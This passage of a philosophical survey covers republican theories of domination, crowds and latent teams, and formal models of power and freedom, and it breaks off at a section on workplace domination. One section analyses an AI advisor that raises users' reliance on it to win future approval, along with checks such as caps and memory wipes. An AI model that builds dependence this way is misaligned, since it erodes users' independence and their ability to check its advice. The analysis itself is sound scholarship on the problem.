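Simpson supports this with an example of a slave and three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two are. Suppose one master wants to interfere and looks for a partner, but the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. Now suppose the first master becomes kind as well. The slave still has reason to please all three, and only their goodwill protects him, so Simpson doesn't see how the change could have freed him.

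The same reasoning applies to a less artificial case. A young Dalit man, a member of the castes once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people in rural India lynched Dalits for this. If an angry Brahmin looks for help in attacking him, his safety depends on the bystanders refusing. In a second version, all the villagers have come to reject the caste system, and he draws water without a thought of danger. On Simpson's reading, republicans must say that the villagers still dominate him, because only their convictions have changed and a conviction is not an external check, even in a community of saints.

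Hardly anyone would accept this about the reformed village. Simpson therefore gives up the demand for external checks and says that people are free if those around them have enough civic virtue not to gang up on them. He sees this as a return to an older republicanism, which held that free government could not survive without virtuous citizens and leaders. The obvious worry is that a master's virtue might then be enough to make his slaves free, even while he still owned them. Simpson is sympathetic to Kolodny's view that the trouble with the master is subordination, which would explain how something could be wrong even if the slave were free.

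Simpson considers how republicans might respond. They might say that I am safe from a crowd if I have as much influence over it as anyone else in it, but an equal say doesn't help a gang member when the rest of the gang turns on him. Or they might rely on social disapproval, which people feel without deciding to and which might therefore protect me without making me depend on anyone's will. Simpson replies that disapproval alone prevents only some theft and even less murder, so somebody has to impose real penalties, and I depend on that person's will. He adds that machines could perhaps one day protect people unintentionally, but other people can't.

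### Teams that are ready to act

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept most of this argument. They agree that the people are not a group agent and that self-restraint would not remove domination. They deny only that every set of people who might act together already has the power to do so.

Lovett and Pettit's example is a woman who jogs through the park near her home every evening. Any two of the people living along her route could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Suppose, as the hardest case for the republican, that two of them want to attack her and would work with a partner. Lovett and Pettit say that these two still don't dominate her, because they aren't yet able to act together. Each would have to know that the other was willing, and know that the other knew this about them. They would also need a plan that was obvious to both, such as a time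 and a place to wait. They can't easily find out about each other, because in a healthy society it is risky to ask neighbours to join an assault. If they do find each other and agree on a plan, they become a gang, and everyone accepts that gangs can dominate people.

A group can also be ready to act without having agreed on anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of them tells the customer to leave, the others will back that person up. The white customers dominate the black customer even if none of them ever speaks.

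Lovett's 2022 book calls a group like this a latent team, meaning that its members have solved the problem of coordinating with one another or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea by comparing the professor with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. A student who charged at the lectern would have no good reason to expect others to join in. But a diner who objected to the homeless man could count on the other diners and the staff for support, and the man knows it. So the diners dominate him, while the students don't dominate the professor.

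This also answers Simpson's dilemma, because the same people can be ready to act for one purpose and not for another. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will support them if they protest against an abuse of the constitution. They may remember earlier protests that worked, and civic groups watch officials and can alert the public. None of this would help someone who wanted to mobilise the country against a randomly chosen neighbour. Lovett and Pettit think the public would be more likely to condemn the attempt than to join it. They don't claim that every democracy is like this. If a government intimidates protesters, or citizens no longer care about abuses, the people may lack the power to resist, and then they do not control the state.

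The reply is convincing about random individuals, but less so about unpopular ones. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, mention the possibility of boycotts in the civil rights era against shops that had desegregated voluntarily. Citizens can coordinate a boycott without a standing organisation, and these boycotts would have punished shopkeepers for treating black customers decently. A people that is good at acting together can use the same habits against a minority or its friends, and whether it does so depends on its norms.

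The three masters are also harder to deal with than the joggers' neighbours. Lovett and Pettit say that Simpson's story leaves out the facts that matter, which are what the masters know about one another and whether they have a plan. They admit that three people could easily come to an understanding, so the slave may have good reason to fear them even before they do. But they attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will form a team, not to any power the masters already have, and they conclude that no team dominates him yet. This seems wrong, because a slave who has to flatter three men because a short conversation between them could ruin him is already at their mercy. Lovett's later wording is better here because it includes groups on the verge of coordinating, but it doesn't settle how close to coordinating a group has to be.

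### How expectations disarm a crowd

Ingham and Lovett use game theory to explain why a crowd can lack a power that each of its members would like it to have. Two strangers are sitting in a restaurant when a customer approaches. They can keep the customer out only if both help block the door. Helping costs each of them *c*, and each gains *v* if the customer stays away. If *c* is 1 and *v* is 10, the results are as follows, with the first stranger's result listed first:

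| | Second stranger helps | Second stranger stays seated |
|---|---|---|
| First stranger helps | 9, 9 | −1, 0 |
| First stranger stays seated | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each stranger does best by helping if they expect the other to help, and by staying seated if they expect the other to stay seated, since a stranger who gets up alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither stranger could do better by changing course alone. If neither expects the other to help, neither has a reason to get up first, however much they dislike the customer. This is true even if *v* rises from 10 to a million.

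Ingham and Lovett therefore say that a group has the power to frustrate a choice only if two things are true: the person choosing would give way if the members acted together, and the members would act together if each cared enough about the outcome. A crowd that fails the second condition is a "mere multitude" and dominates nobody. Real crowds usually face worse obstacles than the strangers in the example, because their members don't know what the others want and each may hope that somebody else will do the work.

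A single person almost always meets the second condition. If Kramer's giant wanted badly enough to stop a neighbour from doing something, he would. This explains why a republican can dismiss the crowd more easily than the giant.

Ingham and Lovett apply their account to two versions of the village well. In the first, all the villagers reject caste and believe that all the others do too. Even if they all secretly came to want the Dalit punished, each would expect to be alone in wanting this, so none would act against him. He is therefore not dominated. In the second, everyone knows that people in the region usually support caste norms and will join in enforcing them, although the villagers at the well today are exceptions. Here the Dalit is dominated, even though nobody present wishes him harm. These verdicts seem right, and Simpson's description of the reformed village doesn't distinguish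 the two versions.

### Powers that people can ignore

Not everyone who has a power dominates people with it. My flatmate could lock me in my room if he were willing to go to prison for it. Ingham and Lovett consider a strong republican view on which he dominates me because some logically possible set of preferences would lead him to do it. They reject this view because it would make freedom impossible, and they think that List and Laura Valentini's theory of "freedom as independence" may imply it. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, similarly objects to that theory that if the possibility of a constraint, however improbable, makes people unfree, then everyone is always unfree.

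Ingham and Lovett propose a more moderate view. They let us ignore a preference that a person might have had if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the person did not have it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone already acts as if they knew that my flatmate was not prepared to go to prison to keep me indoors, so making this common knowledge would change nothing. The law is therefore enough of a check on him.

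By contrast, a husband under traditional family law dominates his wife even if she is certain that he will never interfere. Suppose he has the legal power to stop her from taking a job. Employers can't be sure that he won't use it, so they have less reason to recruit her. She expects that, so she has less reason to train. Schools may not invite her to enrol because they assume she would see no point in it. If everybody knew that everybody knew the husband was harmless, all of them might act differently. This cleverly separates domination from the likelihood of interference, which is central to rival, probability-weighted measures of freedom.

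None of this sets an exact standard for how much protection is enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its protection requirement is too vague for anyone to say for certain.

### Kolodny's criticism

Kolodny's objection in *Being Under the Power of Others* (2019) concerns the state as well as crowds. According to Simpson, an earlier draft argues that an equal but tiny share in a collective decision does not let any one person control it. If so, the state still dominates each citizen, even when the citizens together can check it.

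Kolodny returns to crowds in his 2023 book. He thinks you would plausibly be encroached on if every other will, including those of artificial and corporate bodies, turned against you. Because republicans care about what others could do rather than what they are likely to do, Kolodny concludes that on their view there is no escape from domination.

Pettit says the definition does not make everyone dominated. He distinguishes cases where it is possible *for* an agent to interfere with you from cases where it is only possible *that* an agent who could interfere will come along. In the first case, somebody already has power over you, and you have reason to object even if they are very unlikely to use it. In the second, you have reason to worry only to the extent that such an agent is likely to appear. People who would gladly attack you together, but do not know that the others would join them,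 fall under the second case.

In reply, Kolodny doubts that ignorance of one's own power counts as an external constraint, and he thinks the power is likely to come to light. Pettit accepts that it may come to light, which would make future domination likely, but he considers the point about external constraints irrelevant. He can say that the crowd doesn't have the power, so there is nothing for its ignorance to restrain.

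Kolodny's point still has some force against republicans who describe freedom as secure protection. If two would-be attackers fail to discover each other, the jogger is safe by luck. The Dalit in the reformed village is better protected, because any villager who turned against the Dalit would face opposition from all the others. Their convictions are internal to them, but are still an external obstacle to that villager.

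Pettit counts fairly loose groups as agents. In his 2026 paper, he includes teams that can only carry out ready-made plans, such as lifeguards who have a drill for each kind of emergency on their beach. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers.

### Two gunslingers

In a town without a sheriff, two gunslingers are equally fast and well armed, and either could kill the other by drawing first. Andreas Schmidt discussed such cases in 2018, calling them mutual domination. Lovett held in 2010 that the dominating party must be the more powerful one, which implies that neither gunslinger dominates the other. He has since dropped this requirement, and his 2019 definitions, one published with Pettit and the other with Ingham, don't mention unequal power.

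There is a good case for dropping it. Suppose only one of the men has a gun, so the other is plainly at his mercy. Giving the second man a gun makes them equal, but if whoever draws first always wins, the first man can still shoot him, though he is now at risk as well. If the victim could always fire back before he died, the threat of return fire, rather than the equality itself, would protect both men, since only somebody who didn't mind dying would draw. On Ingham and Lovett's account, the townspeople might be able to ignore that possibility, and then neither gunslinger would dominate the other.

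But dropping the requirement of unequal power makes it harder to avoid counting almost everyone as dominated. Any two neighbours could set fire to each other's houses, and the requirement would rule this out as domination because their power is equal. Without it, a republican has to rely on the law against arson, or on something else that checks both neighbours. The change is also hard to reconcile with Lovett's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "to be dominated is to have a master", since each gunslinger would have to be the other's master. It may be better to say that being at someone's mercy is what matters, and that it usually takes the form of having a master.

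### What the repairs cost

The group-agent reply kept the simple picture of a master and a slave, with the group as the master, but it left nobody able to check the state. Latent teams restore the people's power to do so, but they also make domination depend on social norms. Diners can expect support against a homeless man because their society looks down on him. This brings the republicans closer to Gädeke and others who start from a person's standing, although the republicans can still insist that the diners are the ones who dominate him and that the norms only give them the power to do it.

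Ingham and Lovett say that citizens can control officials only if they care enough about the rule of law to act when others do, so good institutions are not enough without civic virtue. Republicans set out to explain why nobody should have to depend on the goodwill of the powerful, but on this account everyone has to depend on the public spirit of fellow citizens. This is still better than depending on a kind master, because no one person's change of heart can remove the protection.

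The moderate view about which preferences we can ignore has a different problem. By the letter of the test, a master dominates no one if his kindness is already common knowledge. Everyone knows that he would never interfere, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, so announcing it would change nobody's behaviour. Ingham and Lovett say that the test counts the kind master as dominating given ordinary background assumptions about slavery, and in any real slave society people would surely have some doubts left. But republicans originally claimed that a slave has a master however kind the master is and however well everyone knows it. The test would also fail to count Kramer's giant as dominating anyone if his gentleness were common knowledge.

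Majorities also have discretionary power. Somebody has to decide whether to outlaw gambling, for example, and if officials don't decide at their own discretion, the majority that controls them does. Ingham and Lovett observe that popular control moves this discretion from officials to the majority without eliminating it. They leave open whether republicans should admit that such discretion always involves some domination. If so, a free society would have to weigh that domination against the discretion's benefits.

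## Putting domination into a formal model

The arguments about kind masters, muggers and crowds all depend on what one party could do to another and what it would lose by doing so. A formal model requires its author to specify both exactly. To represent domination, it has to include the options a person has, the other parties who can change them, what those parties would lose by doing so, and who decides whether they actually lose it. Most of the models below represent options well, but few represent who controls the losses, which republicans care about most.

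### Three options and three numbers

Suppose B has three options, and A can remove two of them without effort or penalty. A removes both with probability 0.05 and otherwise removes neither. B has 3 options if A doesn't interfere, and 2.9 in expectation, because 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9. But B can count on only 1 option whatever A decides, because A can remove the other two.

Carter and Kramer's version of the non-interference view corresponds to 2.9, because it takes account of how likely interference is. The republican view corresponds to the guaranteed 1, because B has the other two options only as long as A allows it. The gap between 3 and 1 gives a rough measure of how far A dominates B. If A could remove only one option, the guarantee would be 2 and the gap would be smaller. This fits Pettit's remark that contemporary republicans think any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom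 to some extent.

Counting only single options slightly misrepresents Carter and Kramer's view, because they also count combinations of actions, as with the slave who has to bow. If A removes the two options only when B fails to bow, B can choose any of the three options while bowing, but only one without bowing. B therefore has four of the six possible combinations, which is a loss of freedom on their view even if B always bows.

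Now suppose the law fines A for removing options. The effect depends on what A would gain by removing them. Say A would gain nothing on 95 days in 100, 10 on four days, and 50 on one day. A fine of 5 changes nothing, because A's gain still exceeds the fine on all five days when there is something to gain. A fine of 20 deters A on the four days when the gain is 10, and a fine of 60 deters A on all five.

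| Situation | Options while A abstains | Expected options | Guaranteed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| No fine, but A becomes kind and never interferes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine of 20 | 3 | 2.98 | 1 |
| Fine of 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fine of 60 that A can cancel | 3 | 2.9 | 1 |

Kindness and the fine of 60 have the same effect on the expected number, but only the fine raises the guarantee. Even then, the guarantee rises to 3 only if we ignore A's physical ability to remove the two options, which A still has but would never use because of the fine. There are good republican reasons for ignoring it. An early wording of Pettit's definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, describes a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will", and A no longer has impunity. Ingham and Lovett's treatment of the flatmate who would have to go to prison also supports ignoring it.

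The guarantee seems to understate the protection that the fine of 20 gives B. One repair is to make the guarantee depend on how much someone would gain by interfering. With the fine in place, B is sure of three options against anyone who would gain less than 20, but only one against anyone who would gain more. Raising the fine then reduces domination by degrees, as one would want a measure of domination to show.

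The last row of the table shows why the model has to include who controls the cost. A fine that A can cancel is no check on A. If an official can cancel it on a whim, B depends on the official's goodwill as well. On Lovett's 2010 account, effective public rules binding the official would be enough, while Pettit would also ask whether B shares control over the official. The guaranteed number could be 3 whether or not B shares that control, so it can't settle the disagreement.

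List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, uses a formal analysis to argue that republican freedom includes a rule-of-law requirement but liberal freedom does not. Liberals can still want the rule of law, but not as part of what they mean by freedom. In the example, they could support the fine because it keeps A away from B, but they would no longer need it if A became kind.

Counting options is a crude way to measure freedom on any of these views. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare someone who has ten ways of walking to work with someone who can either walk or cycle. The second person has fewer options but arguably more freedom. Fayard and his co-authors also give no credit for an option that is worse in every respect than one the person already has, such as hopping to work on one leg. Their measure is a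 compromise between judging a set of options by its best member and valuing the range of good options in it.

A measure of domination should consider more than B's best option. If only the best option counted, B would seem to lose nothing when A could remove only the two options B likes least. Worse, B would count as escaping A's power just by learning to like whatever A cannot take away.

### Menus

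Economists have mostly studied power and freedom separately, power in voting committees and freedom in individual choice. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, use a single idea for both. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome, as an election does. They consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences.

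A person's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay the same. If φ is the mechanism and R₋ᵢ is what everyone except person *i* reports, *i*'s menu is the set of outcomes φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) for all preferences Rᵢ that *i* might have. In a yes-or-no vote, my menu contains both results if my vote is decisive, and otherwise only the result that will happen anyway.

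People may care about only part of an outcome, such as which room they get but not who gets the others. Basteck and Lojkine therefore split the menu in two. My freedom is the set of outcomes I can bring about for myself, and my power over others is the set of outcomes I can bring about for them. If these sets are finite, their sizes can be used to measure freedom and power.

One of their examples can be illustrated with rooms in a shared flat. Three people choose among rooms *a*, *b* and *c*. Person 1 chooses first, then person 2, and person 3 takes the room that is left. Economists call this rule a serial dictatorship. Persons 2 and 3 both like *a* best, then *b*, then *c*.

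| Person 1 takes | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* |
| *b* | *a* | *c* |
| *c* | *a* | *b* |

Person 1 can get any room, so their freedom is 3. Their power over the other two together is also 3, because each choice leaves the others with a different pair of rooms. Their power over either one alone is only 2, since person 2 always gets *a* or *b* and person 3 always gets *b* or *c*. If person 1 takes *a*, person 2 can take *b* or *c* and leave the other for person 3, so person 2's freedom and power over others are both 2. Person 3 has a menu of 1, so they have no choice and no power.

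Each person's freedom matches their power over others partly because the rule is non-bossy, which means that nobody can change another person's outcome without changing their own. If two different reports would get me the same room, they must also leave everyone else's rooms the same, so I can't bring about more outcomes for others than I can for myself. Basteck and Lojkine use this to prove that a non-bossy person's power over all the others together never exceeds that person's freedom. The two are equal if, in addition, people can never change their own outcome without changing someone else's. This second condition always holds when there are as many rooms as people, since I can't move to a different room unless somebody else does too.

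The rule becomes bossy if person 1 still takes their favourite room, but their ranking of the other two rooms determines which of the other people chooses next. Person 1's freedom is still 3, but they can now bring about six arrangements for the other two people. Bossiness in this sense means having more power over others than freedom of one's own.

### Kind masters and unequal menus

Basteck and Lojkine accept that the slave of a benevolent master can be well off with no power at all. But they show that a rule can't systematically make people well off without giving them power. They assume that each outcome could be somebody's favourite. Then one strategy-proof rule is better than another for some people in some cases, and never worse for anyone, exactly when it gives some people larger menus and removes nothing from anyone's. If a new rule took an outcome off my menu, I would be worse off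 whenever that was the outcome I most wanted. A slave who is well off only because his wishes happen to match the master's would be worse off with different wishes.

Often not everyone can have a larger menu, so it matters who gets the large ones. Serial dictatorship fixes this in advance, so person 1 always has the most freedom. A rule called top trading cycles looks fairer. Each person starts with one room, and they trade in pairs or longer cycles until nobody wants to trade any more.

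But trading can give one person more power over another. Suppose person 1 owns room *a*, person 2 owns *b* and person 3 owns *c*. Person 2 likes *a* best, then *c*, then *b*, while person 3 likes *a* best, then *b*, then *c*. If person 1 keeps *a*, the other two swap, and person 3 gets *b*. If person 1 wants *b*, they swap with person 2, and person 3 is left with *c*. If person 1 wants *c*, they swap with person 3, who gets *a*. So person 1's choice can put person 3 in any of the three rooms, while under the serial dictatorship it could only affect which of two rooms person 3 got.

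Basteck and Lojkine prove a general version of this for four or more people, considering only efficient rules that no group can manipulate. Among these rules, only top trading cycles lets every person have complete freedom for some combination of the others' preferences, but it also sometimes lets one person determine everything about another's outcome. Serial dictatorship and a slight extension of it are the only such rules under which nobody can ever move another person between more than two outcomes. If preferences are independent and every ranking is equally likely, all these rules give the same average freedom, which is (*n* + 1)/2 for *n* people, or 2 for the three flatmates.

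The people who get their way early in the trading are those whose property has the highest market value, so even in a competitive market, people can have power because of their property, without having a monopoly.

### Power without checks

Menus can reproduce the three numbers for A and B. Let B's options be *x*, *y* and *z*. A is either easygoing and doesn't mind what B does, or strict and wants B to do *x*. If A reports being strict, B gets *x*. Otherwise, B gets their own favourite. Neither can gain by lying. B's menu has three options if A is easygoing and one if A is strict, so if A has a 0.05 chance of being strict, the average menu size is 2.9. The liberal and the republican can therefore use the same mathematics and differ only over which of A's possible preferences to consider.

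Basteck and Lojkine use both approaches. When they measure freedom in a particular situation, they take other people's actual preferences as given, so B has a freedom of 3 under an easygoing A. When they compare two rules, they count one as giving a person more freedom only if that person's menu is at least as large under it whatever the others want. By that comparison, abolishing A's veto would make B freer even if A would never have used it, and a republican should agree.

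The measure of A's power over B is less satisfactory. If B most wants *y*, A can bring about either *x* or *y* for B, so A's power over B is 2. If B most wants *x*, B gets *x* whatever A reports, so A's menu for B has only one member and A seems to have no power over B. By this measure, a master would have no power over a slave who had learned to want only what the master would order anyway.

The bigger omission is that the model does not represent whether a power is checked. Basteck and Lojkine think their notion of power is close to the philosophers' concern with domination, but they do not define domination. Suppose we replace A with a judge who can order B to do *x* but must answer to a court of appeal. If the judge can produce the same outcomes as the master, the two have the same menus. We could shrink the judge's menu by writing a rule that ignores unlawful orders, but the model would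 still not specify who enforces that rule or whether the judge's friends could change it. The privileged group from the earlier cases gets its power largely from being able to rewrite the rules, but a mechanism is a rule that nobody inside the model can rewrite.

A non-bossy rule also doesn't protect anyone from a master. If a master cares about everything his slave does, any change he makes to the slave's outcome also changes an outcome that matters to him, so he counts as non-bossy however much power he has. The model also leaves out threats, because a threat makes one person's action depend on another's. Basteck and Lojkine hope that later work will include such strategic responses.

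### A person advised by a machine

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a model around the idea of a guarantee. The model concerns an AI that can only give advice. Such an AI may be less safe than it sounds, because people who find its advice useful may gradually stop checking it, even though they can always ignore it. In Oberman's example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions, which are usually right. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone.

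The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices in which each choice affects the situation one faces next. The person has a default course, which is what they would do without the advisor. In each round they act as the advisor directs with probability ε, and otherwise they act as they would have done anyway. So ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and Oberman calls it the influence coefficient. It changes over time:

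ε in the next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message encourages reliance, as flattering or engaging messages might, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε rises towards two thirds and levels off.

Oberman measures the advisor's power by how far the advisor could move the person's actions and circumstances from their default course, for better or worse. The person's power is what they can still guarantee themselves, by their own standards, if they follow their best plan and the advisor sends the worst possible messages. Oberman presents this use of the worst case as a quantitative version of Pettit's idea, because it measures the person's power against the advisor's will, whether or not the advisor exercises that will.

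In the simplest case, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, which they value at 1, and an easy one, which they value at 0. Without an advisor, they would always do the hard task. An advisor could make them do the easy one whenever they followed its advice, so their guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round, where ε is the advisor's influence. If the influence is 0.19, the guaranteed value is 0.81.

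This number combines a probability with a worst case. The influence coefficient is the chance that the person would go along with the advisor, whereas the 0.05 in the example of A and B was the chance that A would want to interfere. The model makes no assumption about how likely the advisor is to want anything bad. Oberman also considers an advisor that always recommends what the person would have chosen. The person then gets the full value of 1 every round, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε. As Oberman puts it, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". This matches the republican view that a kind master still dominates.

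ε can grow even if the advisor doesn't have power as a goal. Suppose its reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more also approve more. Encouraging reliance lowers approval now, because the message is slightly less useful, but raises it later. Whether the advisor does this depends on how much weight it gives to future approval. In one of Oberman's calculations, an advisor that weights each round at 0.45 times the one before never encourages reliance. At 0.55 it does so for two rounds, which takes ε to 0.19, and then stops. In a second calculation, with slower growth and more weight on future rounds, the advisor never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16.

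Unlike Basteck and Lojkine, Oberman considers checks. A test at launch showing that the person barely follows the advice offers little protection, because the conversation then changes ε. A cap on ε that the conversation can't alter limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose from then on. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to build up the person's reliance.

Even a low cap can allow serious harm if mistakes are permanent. Suppose ε is capped at 0.05, but following one piece of bad advice puts the person in a bad situation permanently. With the worst advisor, the chance that they are still in the good situation falls below one half after 14 rounds. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the person loses about 3.1 out of a possible 10. In the repeated choice between a hard and an easy task, the same influence would reduce their total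 by only 0.5.

### Is high influence domination?

In a supplement to the paper, Oberman treats domination as a high influence coefficient. This seems right for someone who can no longer manage without the advisor and can't tell when it misleads them, but it is too simple as a definition. I might follow a satnav at 95 turns out of 100 and still be able to switch it off whenever I like. A republican would then say I control its influence, however large. Pettit's list of kinds of interference also leaves out honest advice, although it includes misrepresenting an option.

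The model can't represent a driver switching off the satnav, because only the advisor's messages and the passage of time change ε. The person can't decide to rely on the advisor less, or use the advice without obeying it. A driver might do the latter by guessing from an odd detour that there was traffic ahead and choosing a third route. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out such responses. In defence of the simplification, reliance often grows without anyone deciding that it should, and a driver who has forgotten how to find the way may be unable to give up the directions without getting lost. But then the problem comes from what the person would lose by stopping, and a definition of domination would have to include that loss as well as ε.

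Domination also doesn't require influence. A prisoner is in the jailer's power even if the jailer has no influence over what the prisoner thinks best to do. Oberman's measure of the guarantee is more useful than the coefficient ε because we can ask what a person could secure against a jailer, an employer or an advisor, while ε makes sense only for someone whose advice people follow.

### Domination as a use of power

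In London and Heidari's model, from *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), domination depends much more on what the powerful party does. The model builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be. A person's freedom is the set of ways of living they could achieve with their resources, their personal characteristics and the society around them. Some of these are best by the person's own considered values, meaning that no available alternative beats them.

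The model then compares a person's situation before and after an interaction. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if it leaves the person able to live above a basic minimum, and only if it takes away none of their best ways of living without offering something at least as good. If A removes two of B's options, the interaction fails the second condition if one of them was B's favourite and the remaining option is worse, but not if B values the remaining option just as much.

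One party dominates another when it has enough power over the other's information or circumstances to get them to choose what it wants, regardless of their own values. Paternalism and exploitation can both be forms of domination. A son who installs a monitoring device in his mother's home against her wishes may be thinking only of her safety, but if she values her privacy more, he is imposing his own view of her good. London and Heidari's main example of domination through AI is political misinformation. Someone who can decide which information a social media platform shows its users might steer them towards a political movement, whether or not they profit from it.

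Part of this definition describes a power that someone could have without using it, so it seems to apply to a kind master who could get his slave to do anything he wanted. But London and Heidari then describe domination as using one's powers to shape another person's conduct, and their two conditions compare an interaction's effects on a person's freedom. If the master does nothing, there is no interaction whose effects could be compared.

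London and Heidari differ most clearly from Oberman on a helper that always does what the person would want. They call this assistance, describe it as the opposite of domination, and allow it to include some interference. For example, if I am about to board the wrong train and there is no time to explain, a friend who drags me back is helping me. On Oberman's model, a person with a perfectly helpful advisor still cannot guarantee what they value, and the more they rely on the advisor, the less they can guarantee.

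Both models capture something people care about. London and Heidari can explain what is wrong with a manipulative platform even if its users could easily leave, and Oberman can explain why someone might worry about an advisor that has never misled anyone. But a model that compares only people's situations before and after has trouble explaining how a kind master dominates.

### Economists' definitions that could cover a machine

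A definition of power can cover machines if it doesn't restrict what kind of thing can be powerful. The simplest such definition comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's economic model of a "jungle", in which strength replaces property rights. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts the model by adding an AI to a population of humans ranked from weakest to strongest. Each party has a technology of some strength *s* for taking things, and can take all the resources of any party with a lower *s*. Taking uses up no resources, and parties can't become stronger by forming coalitions.

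This is almost exactly A's power over B in the three-option example, and it applies unchanged to a machine. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and an AI stronger than every human wants only 30. The humans keep 70, and they may do quite well as long as the AI's wants stay the same. But they can't guarantee themselves any of it, because the AI could take the rest at will. However, the definition leaves no room for checks, so under it anyone weaker than someone else is at the stronger party's mercy, whereas in a real society the strongest person in the street usually can't take my things without consequences.

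In 1998 the economist Samuel Bowles gave a sufficient condition for power, which *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) reproduces. A has power over B if A can impose or threaten sanctions (penalties) to affect B's actions in ways that further A's interests, and B can't do the same to A. A machine could meet this condition if it had interests and could penalise people. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, there may be other ways of having power.

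Because the condition is one-sided, it doesn't apply to the two equally matched gunslingers. It applies to a kind master if threatening his slaves would further his interests. If he had no use for anything they could do, it wouldn't apply, even though he would have the same legal powers as any other master. *A mathematical theory of power* distinguishes potential power, which is the ability to make threats or promises, from actual power, which is the change in another party's behaviour or welfare.

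*Power relations in Game Theory* (2023) gives a definition closer to actual power: A has power over B if A can get B to do something for A's sake that B would not otherwise do. The definition is meant to capture the visible effects of power, and it leaves out power that serves nobody. Under this definition, a machine that could wreck people's plans but not get them to work for it would have no power over them.

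Another approach is to change a player's preferences and see what else changes. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) describes a measure that compares the outcomes of a game before and after giving a player different preferences, and scales the result against a "local dictator" benchmark in which all the players want the same thing. It can apply to any player, human or not, whose preferences we can write down. The result depends heavily on which preferences we try. Basteck and Lojkine discuss an index by Görlach and Motz that tries only those of the other players. Suppose the only two players are a master and his slave, and the master already gives the slave everything the slave wants. If we give the master the slave's preferences, nothing changes, so the master appears to have no power. We have to imagine him wanting something that nobody in the game wants to detect his power.

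An informal online note, *pettit axioms*, avoids this by scoring what a player could do, as a measure of what Pettit has called alien control. In one example, a player chooses between doing nothing, which leaves both players with 0, and intervening, which lowers that player's payoff by 1 and the other's by 5. A self-interested player will do nothing, but the score still counts the possible loss of 5. It would rise if that loss were 50, even though the predicted outcome would be the same. This is closer to the republican idea than the other definitions are. It also brings back the difficulty about fines, since a possible intervention seems much less worrying if the player who intervenes would lose 1,000 rather than 1.

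These are all definitions of power, and a republican would have to add a condition about control to define domination. Bowles's condition that B can't do the same to A is the closest to one. But a court can protect citizens from a stronger neighbour even if they can't threaten the neighbour back.

### Who the dominating party is

The models also differ in who can count as a dominator. The table lists the party that could dominate under each model, whether or not it does so in a particular case.

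| Model | What makes a party powerful | Who that party can be |
|---|---|---|
| Three-option example | It can remove someone's options at will | Anyone or anything able to do so on purpose |
| Basteck and Lojkine | Its preferences affect other people's outcomes | A participant with preferences, but never the rule itself |
| Oberman | A person follows its advice | The AI advisor |
| London and Heidari | It gets a person to serve its goals | A human being, who may use an AI |
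| *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* | It can take weaker parties' resources | A human or an AI |
| Bowles's definition | It can penalise people who can't do the same back | Anyone or anything with interests |

London and Heidari use "agent" to mean a human being, so in their model an AI can be a means of domination but can't dominate anyone. Basteck and Lojkine's model is less restrictive, and a machine's place in it depends on its job. If an algorithm assigns rooms by applying a fixed rule to people's reports, it is the mechanism and has no power over anyone. Any power belongs to the people who report, and whoever chose the algorithm doesn't appear in the model. If the algorithm has aims of its own that affect who gets which room, it is a participant, and we can work out its menu like anyone else's.

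Suppose a company runs a chatbot that people consult about their savings, and many of them have stopped checking what it tells them. In Oberman's model, the chatbot is the powerful party and the company doesn't appear. In London and Heidari's model, the powerful party is whoever in the company uses the chatbot to steer people's savings, and if nobody does, there is no domination. We can't choose between the models on mathematical grounds, because Oberman's equations would be the same if a human financial advisor sent the messages or the company's managers wrote every one. The equations measure how much a person stands to lose to whoever chooses the messages, and we have to find out separately who that is.

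## Testing for domination in work and markets

Employers tell most adults what to do for much of the week, and they can usually dismiss anyone who refuses. This looks like the power to interfere at will that republicans object to, at least when losing the job would hurt the worker. A worker who could leave one job in the morning and start an equally good one in the afternoon would lose nothing by being dismissed, so it is hard to see what power the employer would have.

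Some economists have argued that real firms are like this. O'Shea (2019), in *Are Workers Dominated?*, quotes Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who wrote in 1972 that a firm has no more authority over its workers than the parties to any market contract have over each other. On their view, an employer who dismisses a worker is like a shopper who changes grocers.

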